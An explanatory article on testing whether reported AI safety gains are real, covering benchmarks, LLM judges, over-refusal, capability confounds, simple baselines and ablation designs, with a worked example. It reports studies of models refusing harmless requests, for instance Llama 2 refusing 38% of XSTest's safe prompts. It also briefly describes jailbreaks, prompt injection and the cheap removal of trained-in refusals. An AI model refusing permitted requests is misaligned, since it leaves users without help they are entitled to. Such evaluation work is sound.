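# Testing whether reported gains from AI safety methods are real: ablations, simple baselines and benchmark saturation

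## What does a reported safety gain claim?

An AI safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes help with a crime, invent facts, or obey commands an attacker has hidden in a web page. Researchers who propose a method usually report how often such failures occur on a public test with and without it, and the drop between the two rates is the safety gain.

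### Kinds of method

Methods differ mainly in where they intervene. Training changes the model itself. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a finished model and train it further on requests paired with the answers it should give, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Training adjusts the model to reduce the value of a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Any new training method therefore competes with a simple one that needs few refusal examples and already prevents many unsafe responses.

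Prompting puts a written instruction before each conversation without changing the model. Filtering adds a separate program that screens requests or answers. A monitor checks the conversation, the model's written reasoning or its internal computations for signs of trouble. Other methods directly change the numbers that the network computes between request and answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. It describes tools that interpret a model's internals as rarely competitive in practice.

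### Benchmarks and scores

A shared benchmark is a public test set with a scoring rule, on which different groups report results so that readers can compare them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a typical example, assembled 510 harmful behaviors, released 100 for developing methods and reserved 410 for the final test. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test setups, and their comparisons rarely overlapped. The length of the answer the model generates during the test, which nobody had standardized, could change the score by up to 30%.

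The simplest score is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack might disguise a forbidden request (a "jailbreak") or plant instructions in material the model reads ("prompt injection"). A lower rate is safer on both measures.

Both rates depend on a judgment about which answers count. A model can comply with a harmful request and still provide nothing dangerous, so a classifier for refusals and a classifier for harmful content can show different trends. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used both and found that, for one small model, harmfulness fell over the course of fine-tuning while compliance rose overall.

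Human graders are slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) or a simpler automatic classifier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One evaluator missed 35 of the 48 successes that humans had identified and added 45 of its own, so its total was close to the human count even though most of the successes it reported were wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, found that standard automated judges significantly overestimate attack success. In the smaller study, some evaluators overestimated it and others underestimated it. Changing the judge between the "before" and "after" measurements could therefore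 create a gain or hide one.

Headroom is the distance between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report gains as a share of it:

headroom closed = (new score − untreated score) / (perfect score − untreated score)

A value of 1 means a perfect result, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the method made things worse. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the limit that it no longer separates methods. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks.

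A low failure rate can also come with over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. To detect it, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest*, including one that asks where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. A short safety instruction raised another model's outright refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. In the extreme case, a model follows a trivial policy (a fixed rule that needs no safety method) of refusing every request. Its harmful compliance rate is zero, but it is useless.

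Real methods can come close to that policy. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on adversarial prompts cut a small model's attack success rate from 20.1% to about 1%, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods. On HarmBench, the methods that failed their over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, against 28.6% for the methods that passed, so a ranking by safety score alone would have favored the methods that failed.

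Detectors need a different measure because they give each case a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a lie detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

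### A worked example

In an invented but ordinary case, a benchmark contains 400 harmful requests, and an untreated model carries out 80 of them, for a harmful compliance rate of 20%. A research group collects new safety data, devises a new loss function and trains the model with both. The new model carries out 32 requests, or 8%. The group reports a 12-percentage-point improvement and names the method after the loss function.

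Someone else then trains the same starting model on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning. This model carries out 36 requests, or 9%.

| Model | Requests carried out | Harmful compliance rate | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 80 of 400 | 20% | 0% |
| New data, ordinary fine-tuning | 36 of 400 | 9% | 55% |
| New data, new loss function | 32 of 400 | 8% | 60% |

The measured gain is 12 points, but 11 of them come from the data and only 1, a difference of four answers, comes from the new loss. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, meaning whatever the new method is compared with. The gain is 12 points over the untreated model and 1 point over ordinary fine-tuning, and both figures are correct. A developer who wants a safer model has good reason to use the data but, so far, very little reason to use the new loss.

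### Four claims in one sentence

"Our method improves safety" makes four claims: the score changed, the named idea caused the change, no simpler method would have done as well, and the change holds outside the benchmark. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

The most modest claim is that the score changed, and even here a bare comparison of two numbers can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish between describing a result, inferring something general from it, and judging that one system is safer. If one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, the first number is larger, but whether the first jailbreak is better depends on what each number estimates. They point out that no one would accept a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the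 old one, yet mismatches of this sort are common in published attack success rates. Checking this claim means scoring both models on the same requests, with the same settings and the same judge, and repeating the training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix its chance elements) to see how much results vary. The benchmark also needs enough headroom for a difference to show.

Readers tend to infer for themselves that a paper's method caused the gain it reports. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observes that a paper presenting a benchmark win implies that its own innovation produced the difference. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without finding out which ones matter, and that sometimes a single change is responsible for the whole improvement.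 Researchers can check with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much of the gain depends on it. In the worked example, the ablation keeps the new data and restores the standard loss.

Gains don't always come from the data. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that most of the gain depended on changing the training method. When the agents could build any data they liked but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5% of the headroom. Allowing one extra term in the training objective raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The test used one run per condition on a single small model, so it is weak evidence about training in general, but it does suggest that guessing which part of a method matters is unreliable.

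Testing whether something simpler would have done as well requires a simple baseline, a well-known alternative that takes little effort, such as a written instruction or ordinary fine-tuning. In the worked example, one experiment serves as both an ablation and a baseline comparison, because removing the new loss leaves ordinary fine-tuning. Usually the two checks need separate experiments, because an ablation only tests parts of the method. If a one-paragraph instruction to the untreated model also brought harmful compliance down to 8%, an ablation would not reveal this. Some papers build the baseline comparison into their measurements. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses an ordinarily fine-tuned model as its reference, so a reported drop in harmful compliance is a drop beyond what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

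*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) re-examined training methods that protect image classifiers from inputs altered to fool them. TRADES, a prominent newer method, had a reported error rate of 43.4% under attack. The older standard method reached 43.2% when the researchers stopped its training early, at the best point. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping, and without it the error rate rose to 50.6%. The researchers judged that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

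The problem persists, at least outside safety research. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write quick baselines for 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that introduced new deep learning methods. The typical baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. "Simple" is used loosely, since the baselines could include small neural networks, but they ran without pretrained models or specialized chips and had a 30-minute limit.

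To show that a gain holds outside the benchmark, researchers need to test the method on a held-out benchmark, one that was not used to develop or choose the method. Chen and colleagues let one team of agents improve a model against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The improvement was real but almost entirely confined to that benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not optimized against.

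Passing several held-out benchmarks shows only that a method does well on benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which count minor and serious failures equally. They note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Ablations and baselines can't show whether a better score means less harm in actual use, because that requires evidence from actual use. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real uses among the main difficulties for policymakers.

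### The cost of getting it wrong

Companies increasingly protect a model with several layers of safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. A deployer who adds a layer because of a misread benchmark result may get no more protection than a simpler measure already provided, and may relax other precautions because of it. Misread results can also waste researchers' time. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of published advances in language modeling that were credited to complex new network designs but turned out to come from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best. In the worked example, the equivalent error would be spending years refining a loss function that added 1 point while neglecting the data that added 11.

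## What should a safety method be compared with?

In the worked example, adding a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gain attributable to the new loss function from 12 points to 1. This is one of six comparisons that matter for a safety method, and each rules out a different explanation for a better score.

| Compare the new method with | A better result rules out that |
|---|---|
| The untreated model | the score was already this good |
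| A trivial policy, such as refusing everything | the method only makes the model more cautious about everything |
| A more capable model with no safety method | general progress would have brought the same gain |
| A written instruction | a paragraph of text would have been enough |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | the gain came entirely from the data |
| The best earlier method | existing methods were already as good |

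A method that passes a comparison near the bottom of the table still needs the comparisons near the top. If every earlier method is worse than a written instruction, a new method can beat all of them and still be worse than the instruction.

### The untreated model and the trivial policy

A failure rate means little without the untreated model's rate, since 8% is an improvement if the model started at 20% and a setback if it started at 5%. But an untreated model is easy to beat, because nearly any training that includes some refusal examples will lower the failure rate.

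Refusing every request gives 0% harmful compliance but 100% over-refusal, so a comparison with this trivial policy needs both numbers.

Refusing at random is a more demanding version of the same test. Suppose that a program in front of the untreated model in the worked example turned away 60% of all requests at random. Harmful compliance would fall from 20% to 8%, matching the new loss function, and at least 60% of harmless requests would go unanswered. A score of 8% is therefore evidence that a method recognizes harm only if the method refuses far fewer than 60% of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a similar trade-off: models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tend to have worse scores for over-refusal.

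Detectors have trivial policies too. R-Judge is a benchmark on which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that get the label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated the F1 score of a model that labels every record unsafe. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, 52.7%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly labelled 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702, barely more than a model that labels everything unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average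 of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, avoids this problem because labelling everything unsafe scores only 0.5.

### A more capable model with no safety method

Some safety scores improve as models become more capable, even without any safety work, because a model that knows more and reasons better makes fewer mistakes of certain kinds. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how common this was among the benchmarks of the time. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

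They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most from one another:

capability score = w₁ × (test 1) + w₂ × (test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (test 12)

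The weights are the same for every model and are larger for tests that separate the models better. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark oriented so that higher means safer:

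| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
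| Three jailbreak attacks on HarmBench | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, one common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration hasn't improved.

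This comparison matters less when researchers test a method on one fixed model, as in the worked example, because capability stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep testing this way once a benchmark becomes popular, since developers can then raise the score simply by building a stronger model. The comparison is essential when a claim is about two different models, such as when a company presents its new release as safer than the last one. It also matters when the new training makes the model generally better.

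Correlations across released models are only indirect evidence of what capability does by itself. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where the researchers presented their results, a reader objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work, which could produce a correlation on its own. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and that they depend on which models and tests are included, but defended them as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist. The results for base models, which have not had the usual chat and safety training, partly answer the objection. Among these models, TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7%, and sycophancy at −65.6%. A high correlation can also mean either that more capable models really will solve the problem or that the benchmark fails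 to capture it, and the researchers concede the second possibility.

Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks track capability, but they also give reasons to distrust individual figures. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same property. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability is negative. These findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

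Wang and colleagues found that such correlations are unstable in small samples. Two agent-safety scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. In a quarter of random seven-model groups, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. *Safetywashing* used more models, but its exact percentages still warrant caution. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that many of the benchmarks with low capability correlations barely correlate with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests, so they don't all measure a single property that could be called "safety".

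For jailbreaks and similar attacks, a more capable model is a poor substitute for a safety method. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to human attackers. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that companies put into them. However, developers who claim that a method makes models more truthful should show that the gain exceeds what a larger model from the same family achieves without it.

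### Instructions, ordinary training and earlier methods

A written instruction takes minutes to write and needs no training, so a method that can't beat one has little practical value unless it has some advantage other than its score. How hard an instruction is to beat varies widely, so each method has to be tested against one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety instructions reduced unsafe behavior by only 5–10% on four agent benchmarks, based on figures published by the benchmarks' developers. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering what a model writes, plain instructions beat more elaborate methods. The instruction also has to be a serious attempt, because one hasty sentence is too weak a comparison for a method that took months to develop.

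Comparing a method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data separates the method's effect from the data's. The new loss function in the worked example barely passes this comparison, but other methods do much better in controlled tests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on safe reasoning they generated themselves. A simpler competitor, SafePath, teaches the model to begin its thinking about a harmful request with a short safety reminder. SafePath normally uses a smaller training set, so the researchers retrained it on the same prompts as ThinkSafe. Its average harm rate was 11.50%, against 4.50% for ThinkSafe. The models still learned from different answers, and the researchers attribute the difference in harm rates to ThinkSafe's self-generated ones.

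*SafeEvo* (2026) used a placebo-like control. The method updates only a small set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that its developers had identified as responsible for refusals. The control updates the same number of parameters, chosen at random. On HarmBench, the attack success rate for one Llama model was 5.48% with the method and 20.28% with the control, and the method also did better on the two other models tested. This rules out the possibility that any update of that size would have worked as well, but it doesn't test whether the method also beats ordinary training of the whole model.

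A paper that claims an advance would naturally compare its method with the best earlier one, but that earlier method may never have been compared with a strong simple baseline. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes how this problem spreads when researchers compare a new deep learning method only with other deep learning methods, whose developers had used weak baselines.

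Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep learning methods for recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. Carefully tuned simple methods often outperformed six of those seven. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the published neural network. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar problem in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often reported more than double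 the accuracy of decade-old methods, but with proper tuning most methods performed about equally well. In domain generalization, where a model has to handle kinds of data it never trained on, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the specialized methods.

### What makes a comparison fair

A new safety method and the methods it is compared with should start from the same model and have the same data, compute, tuning effort and access. Otherwise the comparison can be unfair even if nobody is dishonest. Musgrave and colleagues point to a widely cited 2017 paper that built its method on a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used GoogleNet. On a standard set of bird photographs, ResNet50 scored 48.7 before any metric learning and GoogleNet scored 41.1, so much of the reported gain probably came from the choice of network. A safety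 paper would make the same mistake if it tested a new method on a recent model and copied a competitor's score from an older one.

A comparison can train every method on the same amount of data or train each on the amount it was designed for. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on about 1,000 examples and cuts the training sets of competitors that normally use more to match. This shows which method performs best with 1,000 examples, but a competitor designed for a larger set might be better at full size. *ThinkSafe* makes both comparisons for one competitor, SafePath, by reporting its results in its original configuration and again with matched prompts.

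Compute includes what the model uses to produce each answer as well as what it uses in training. If a new method makes the model reason for three times as long before it answers, the baseline should be allowed to reason for as long too. Otherwise the extra reasoning could explain the gain.

Equal tuning effort is harder for a reader to verify. Training involves many settings, such as how fast the model changes and when to stop, and developers tend to spend more time adjusting these for their own method. *SafeGene* (2026) gives every method the same 9,000 task examples, and gives the same 3,000 safety examples to each method that needs them. But it takes the competitors' settings from their original papers or code, and these may suit other models better. In the recommender study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple baseline on each dataset. One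 neural method they re-examined had been published with its best settings but no information on how its competitors were tuned. In metric learning, most papers had chosen settings using the test results, which makes a method look better than it is.

A safety method should be compared with at least one simple method that has the same access, meaning that it can see or change the same things. Anyone with an ordinary account can write an instruction, but editing a model's parameters or reading its internal computations requires the model itself. A detector that reads internal computations should be compared with a simple detector that also reads them, such as a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the internal signals). If it is compared only with a detector that reads the finished text, its advantage may come from the extra access rather than the new technique.

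### How much of the gain a simple baseline recovers

Ellington and colleagues summarize the comparison with a simple baseline in one number:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (new method − trivial)

All three terms are scores on the same benchmark. A value of 1 means the simple baseline matches the new method, and a higher value means the baseline does better. A value of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial reference.

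In the worked example, with the untreated model as the reference, the strength of ordinary fine-tuning is (9 − 20) / (8 − 20) = 11/12, or about 0.92. The formula also works for rates that should be low because the minus signs cancel. Dividing the two shares of headroom closed, 55% by 60%, gives the same result.

For harmful compliance, the reference has to be the untreated model, because the measure only makes sense if the new method beats the reference. Refusing everything is also a trivial policy, but its harmful compliance rate is 0%, which is better than that of either trained model. With that policy as the reference, the formula would give 9/8, suggesting that the simple baseline beat the new method when it did slightly worse. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gain. A value of 0.92 can mean that the baseline is strong or that neither method achieved much, and readers need the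 original rates to tell which.

Ellington and colleagues took their 36 tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks include predicting how fast an enzyme works and how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. None of them is a safety task. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, made five attempts at each. The baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. They recovered a median of 95.5% of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor (85.7% on average), but less than half of it on six tasks.

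Some features of the design may have made the baselines look better than they were. The task files included the published score for most tasks, and the model may have seen the papers or datasets during its training. The researchers compared its results with published scores and did not rerun the original methods. Some of the baselines were also not very simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. Another 23 attempts produced no usable predictions. Counting them as zeros lowers the average to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

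The short time limit may have lowered the baselines' scores. On a separate set of nine tasks, a five-hour limit for repeated attempts raised the average from 0.88 to 0.96, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results don't show how often simple baselines match AI safety methods. The tasks have known right answers and a single score, whereas a safety method has to handle both harmful and harmless requests, often against attackers who adapt to it. The procedure is easier to apply to safety research than the percentage is. If a language model can write a respectable baseline in one short session, researchers have little excuse for leaving one out of a safety paper.

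### When a simple baseline is the wrong comparison

Defenders of a new method can reply that the simple baseline matches the method's score but is easier to remove, costs more to run or explains nothing. Each of these replies can be right but needs its own evidence.

Ease of removal matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and delete a written instruction or switch off a filter. A filter may match unlearning (training meant to erase dangerous knowledge) on a benchmark and yet give no protection after release. But training is not automatically more durable. AISI reports that basic techniques can also cheaply remove trained-in refusals from open-weight models. The objection that simple baselines are too easy to remove succeeds when the weights are public and the researchers show that their own method survives attempts to remove it. It is much weaker when a company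 runs the model on its own computers, because users cannot delete the instruction. They can still write prompts designed to make the model ignore it, so a fair test includes such attacks.

A trained method that only matches a simple baseline may still be worth using if it costs less, which depends on scale. A long instruction adds text to every request and a filter may require a second model, while training is mostly a one-time expense. For a service with millions of requests a day, a trained method with the same score as a long instruction could therefore be the better choice. For a small deployment, training may cost more than it ever saves, and sometimes the simple baseline is cheaper in every respect. A paper can defend its method on cost if it reports the costs of both the method and the baseline, and the method saves money at the scale where people would use it.

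A method that scores no better than a simple baseline can still be worth having for what it reveals about the model. Ellington and colleagues accept that equal scores don't settle whether a method offers interpretability or scientific insight. Such insight justifies the method if the paper's main claim is about understanding and the researchers test that claim directly. *SafeEvo*'s random control is such a test, because an explanation of where refusals come from would be doubtful if random parameters had worked just as well. Insight isn't enough if the paper's claim is that the method makes models safer, since an instruction with the same effect would do that too.

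Developers can also combine a method with the simple baseline, in which case comparing one against the other may be the wrong test. For example, an instruction and a new training method might each reduce harmful compliance from 20% to 9%. If using both reduces it to 3%, the training is worth having even though it does no better than the instruction on its own. If the rate stays at 9%, the training adds nothing for a developer who already uses the instruction. The relevant test compares the instruction alone with the instruction plus the training, and measures over-refusal in both cases.

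## How does an ablation show which part of a method did the work?

Most safety methods combine several changes, such as new training data, a new loss function and a new instruction. An ablation tests these changes one by one. In the worked example, the new loss added 1 point when the model already had the new data. It might add more, or nothing, to a model trained on other data. How much a part contributes depends on which other parts are present, and ablation designs differ mainly in how they handle this.

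### Removing or adding one part at a time

In the simplest design, researchers remove one part of the full method, retrain the model and record the new score, then put that part back and remove the next. A method with five parts needs six training runs, one for the full method and one with each part removed.

The reverse design starts from the untreated model and adds parts in sequence until the method is complete. The gains credited to each part always sum to the total gain, but the order in which the parts are added affects how much credit each one gets. Most papers use one of these two designs, according to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a statistics guide for engineering researchers.

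*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, includes a draft ablation table for agents to summarize, in which modules are added one at a time. Accuracy is 61.2 for the baseline, 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with A, B and C. The draft's intended conclusion is that module A provides the largest gain, but A was added first, and no row shows B or C without it. If B alone also reached 66, A's larger gain would reflect only the order in which the modules were added. In another task, agents examine 150 experiment logs to identify which configurations are missing from an ablation and judge whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking.

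### Why one part at a time can mislead

Suppose a method with two parts, A and B, cuts harmful compliance from 20% to 8%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| How the parts relate | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit to each part when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 20% | 9% | 9% | 8% | 1 point |
| Independent | 20% | 14% | 14% | 8% | 6 points |
| Synergistic | 20% | 19% | 19% | 8% | 11 points |

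Redundant parts mostly prevent the same failures, as a filter and refusal training might if both stop the same requests. Removing either one reduces the 12-point gain by only 1 point, so each looks almost useless, although each can deliver 11 points by itself. A developer who dropped both because of the ablation would be back at 20%.

Synergistic parts depend on each other. Removing either one reduces the gain by 11 points, and these reductions add up to 22 points even though the whole gain is only 12. A developer who concluded that part A is worth 11 points and adopted it alone would gain only 1 point.

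Adding the parts one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If the parts are redundant, the first one added is credited with 11 points and the second with 1, while synergistic parts get 1 and then 11. Averaging over both orders gives each part 6 points in all three cases, which hides the difference between the cases.

Looking at all four combinations together, known as a factorial design, settles the matter. The interaction measures how far the parts overlap or depend on each other:

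interaction = gain from both − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

Subtracting the gain from each part alone from their combined gain gives 12 − 11 − 11 = −10 for the redundant parts, 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 for the independent parts, and 12 − 1 − 1 = +10 for the synergistic parts. A developer can keep whichever of two redundant parts uses fewer resources, but should keep or drop synergistic parts together.

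With two parts, removing one at a time gives all four scores, provided that the paper also reports the untreated model. The mistake is then to look only at the drops from the full method. With three parts, removing one at a time never tests any part alone. Three parts have eight possible combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024. The statistics guide suggests fractional designs, which test a chosen subset of the combinations and can still estimate selected interactions. A smaller check is to test each part alone as well as removing each one, which takes 12 versions for five parts, including the full method and the untreated model. If a part's gain alone is much larger than the drop from removing it, other parts overlap with it. If the gain is much smaller than the drop, the part probably depends on the others.

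Both patterns occur in practice, though the clearest examples come from outside safety research. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) tested a three-step process in which a language model helps monitor other machine learning systems. The full process was 88.3% accurate. Removing one step at a time reduced accuracy to 20.5%, 23.1% and 69.2%. These drops add up to about 152 points, far more than the entire score. The study reasonably interprets this as a sign that the steps depend on one another.

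*ZenBrain* (2026) proposes a memory system for AI agents and reports an ablation that removed 15 components one at a time. Under moderate load, most removals did not seem to lower quality, but some of those same removals did under stress. The experiment used simulated stand-ins for the components, so it shows that redundancy can reverse the conclusions drawn from a whole ablation table, but not how often this happens in real systems.

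### What "off" means

Removing a part may also disrupt the parts that use its output. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), using a prompt injection defense that their own group had built. The defense sits between a language model and its external tools and blocks suspected attacks. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones, 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts, to a small classifier.

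The classifier's measured contribution depended on how the researchers handled those 7,453 prompts after switching it off. When they let the prompts move on as if the system had approved them, 674 decisions changed. When they left the prompts unresolved, in which case the system blocks most of them, 135 changed. The system's own fallback treats every such prompt as an attack, and under that rule only 12 changed.

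The researchers then left the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "attack" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and always answering "harmless" changed 140. Because of the system's other rules, the classifier's answers could affect at most 152 decisions, so most of the 674 changes came from side effects of switching it off. A better classifier in the same position would have made almost no improvement.

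This result comes from one system with unusually cautious rules, although a simulation built from public classifiers gave similar results when nearly all the prompts reaching the classifier were attacks. The design flaw is widespread. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defenses and found that 16 were tested by removing or isolating their parts, but only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the inputs of a removed part.

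Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, use "ablation" in a related sense. They switch off part of a finished network, such as a group of artificial neurons, and see which behavior disappears, without retraining the network afterwards. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) points out that such experiments measure what a finished model depends on when it runs. A model that never had the part during training might have learned to manage without it. Ablating a training method instead tests whether developers needed the removed part to get the result.

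Interpretability researchers also have to decide what it means to turn part of a network off. The simplest choice is to set the part's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network and not necessarily neutral. Alternatives include the part's average output, its output on a different input, and whichever constant harms the model's performance least. All of these replace the output instead of deleting it, much like the constant answers in the prompt-injection study.

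### Matched substitutes

A matched substitute, such as the standard loss in the worked example, differs from the original part only in the feature under test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* rates using a matched substitute as the most rigorous design when a part has a natural simpler counterpart.

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASCL, a method that teaches a reasoning model to look up safety rules with a search tool when a request seems risky, so that it doesn't have to memorize them. The model first learns from examples of such lookups. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries several answers to each request and training favors the ones that score well. Wang, Wang and colleagues also built a substitute for their training data.

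A good result could come from the lookups or from well-written examples. To separate these explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite the examples without lookups. A phrase like "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" became "According to my safety guidelines". They then trained a model on the rewritten data in the same two stages.

That model ranked last of four versions in general reasoning. The researchers describe a shortfall in reasoning, not in safety, so the experiment is stronger evidence that lookups preserve reasoning ability than that they make the model safer. The match was also imperfect, because the researchers drew a fresh sample of prompts for the rewritten set and left out two penalties that make sense only for lookups.

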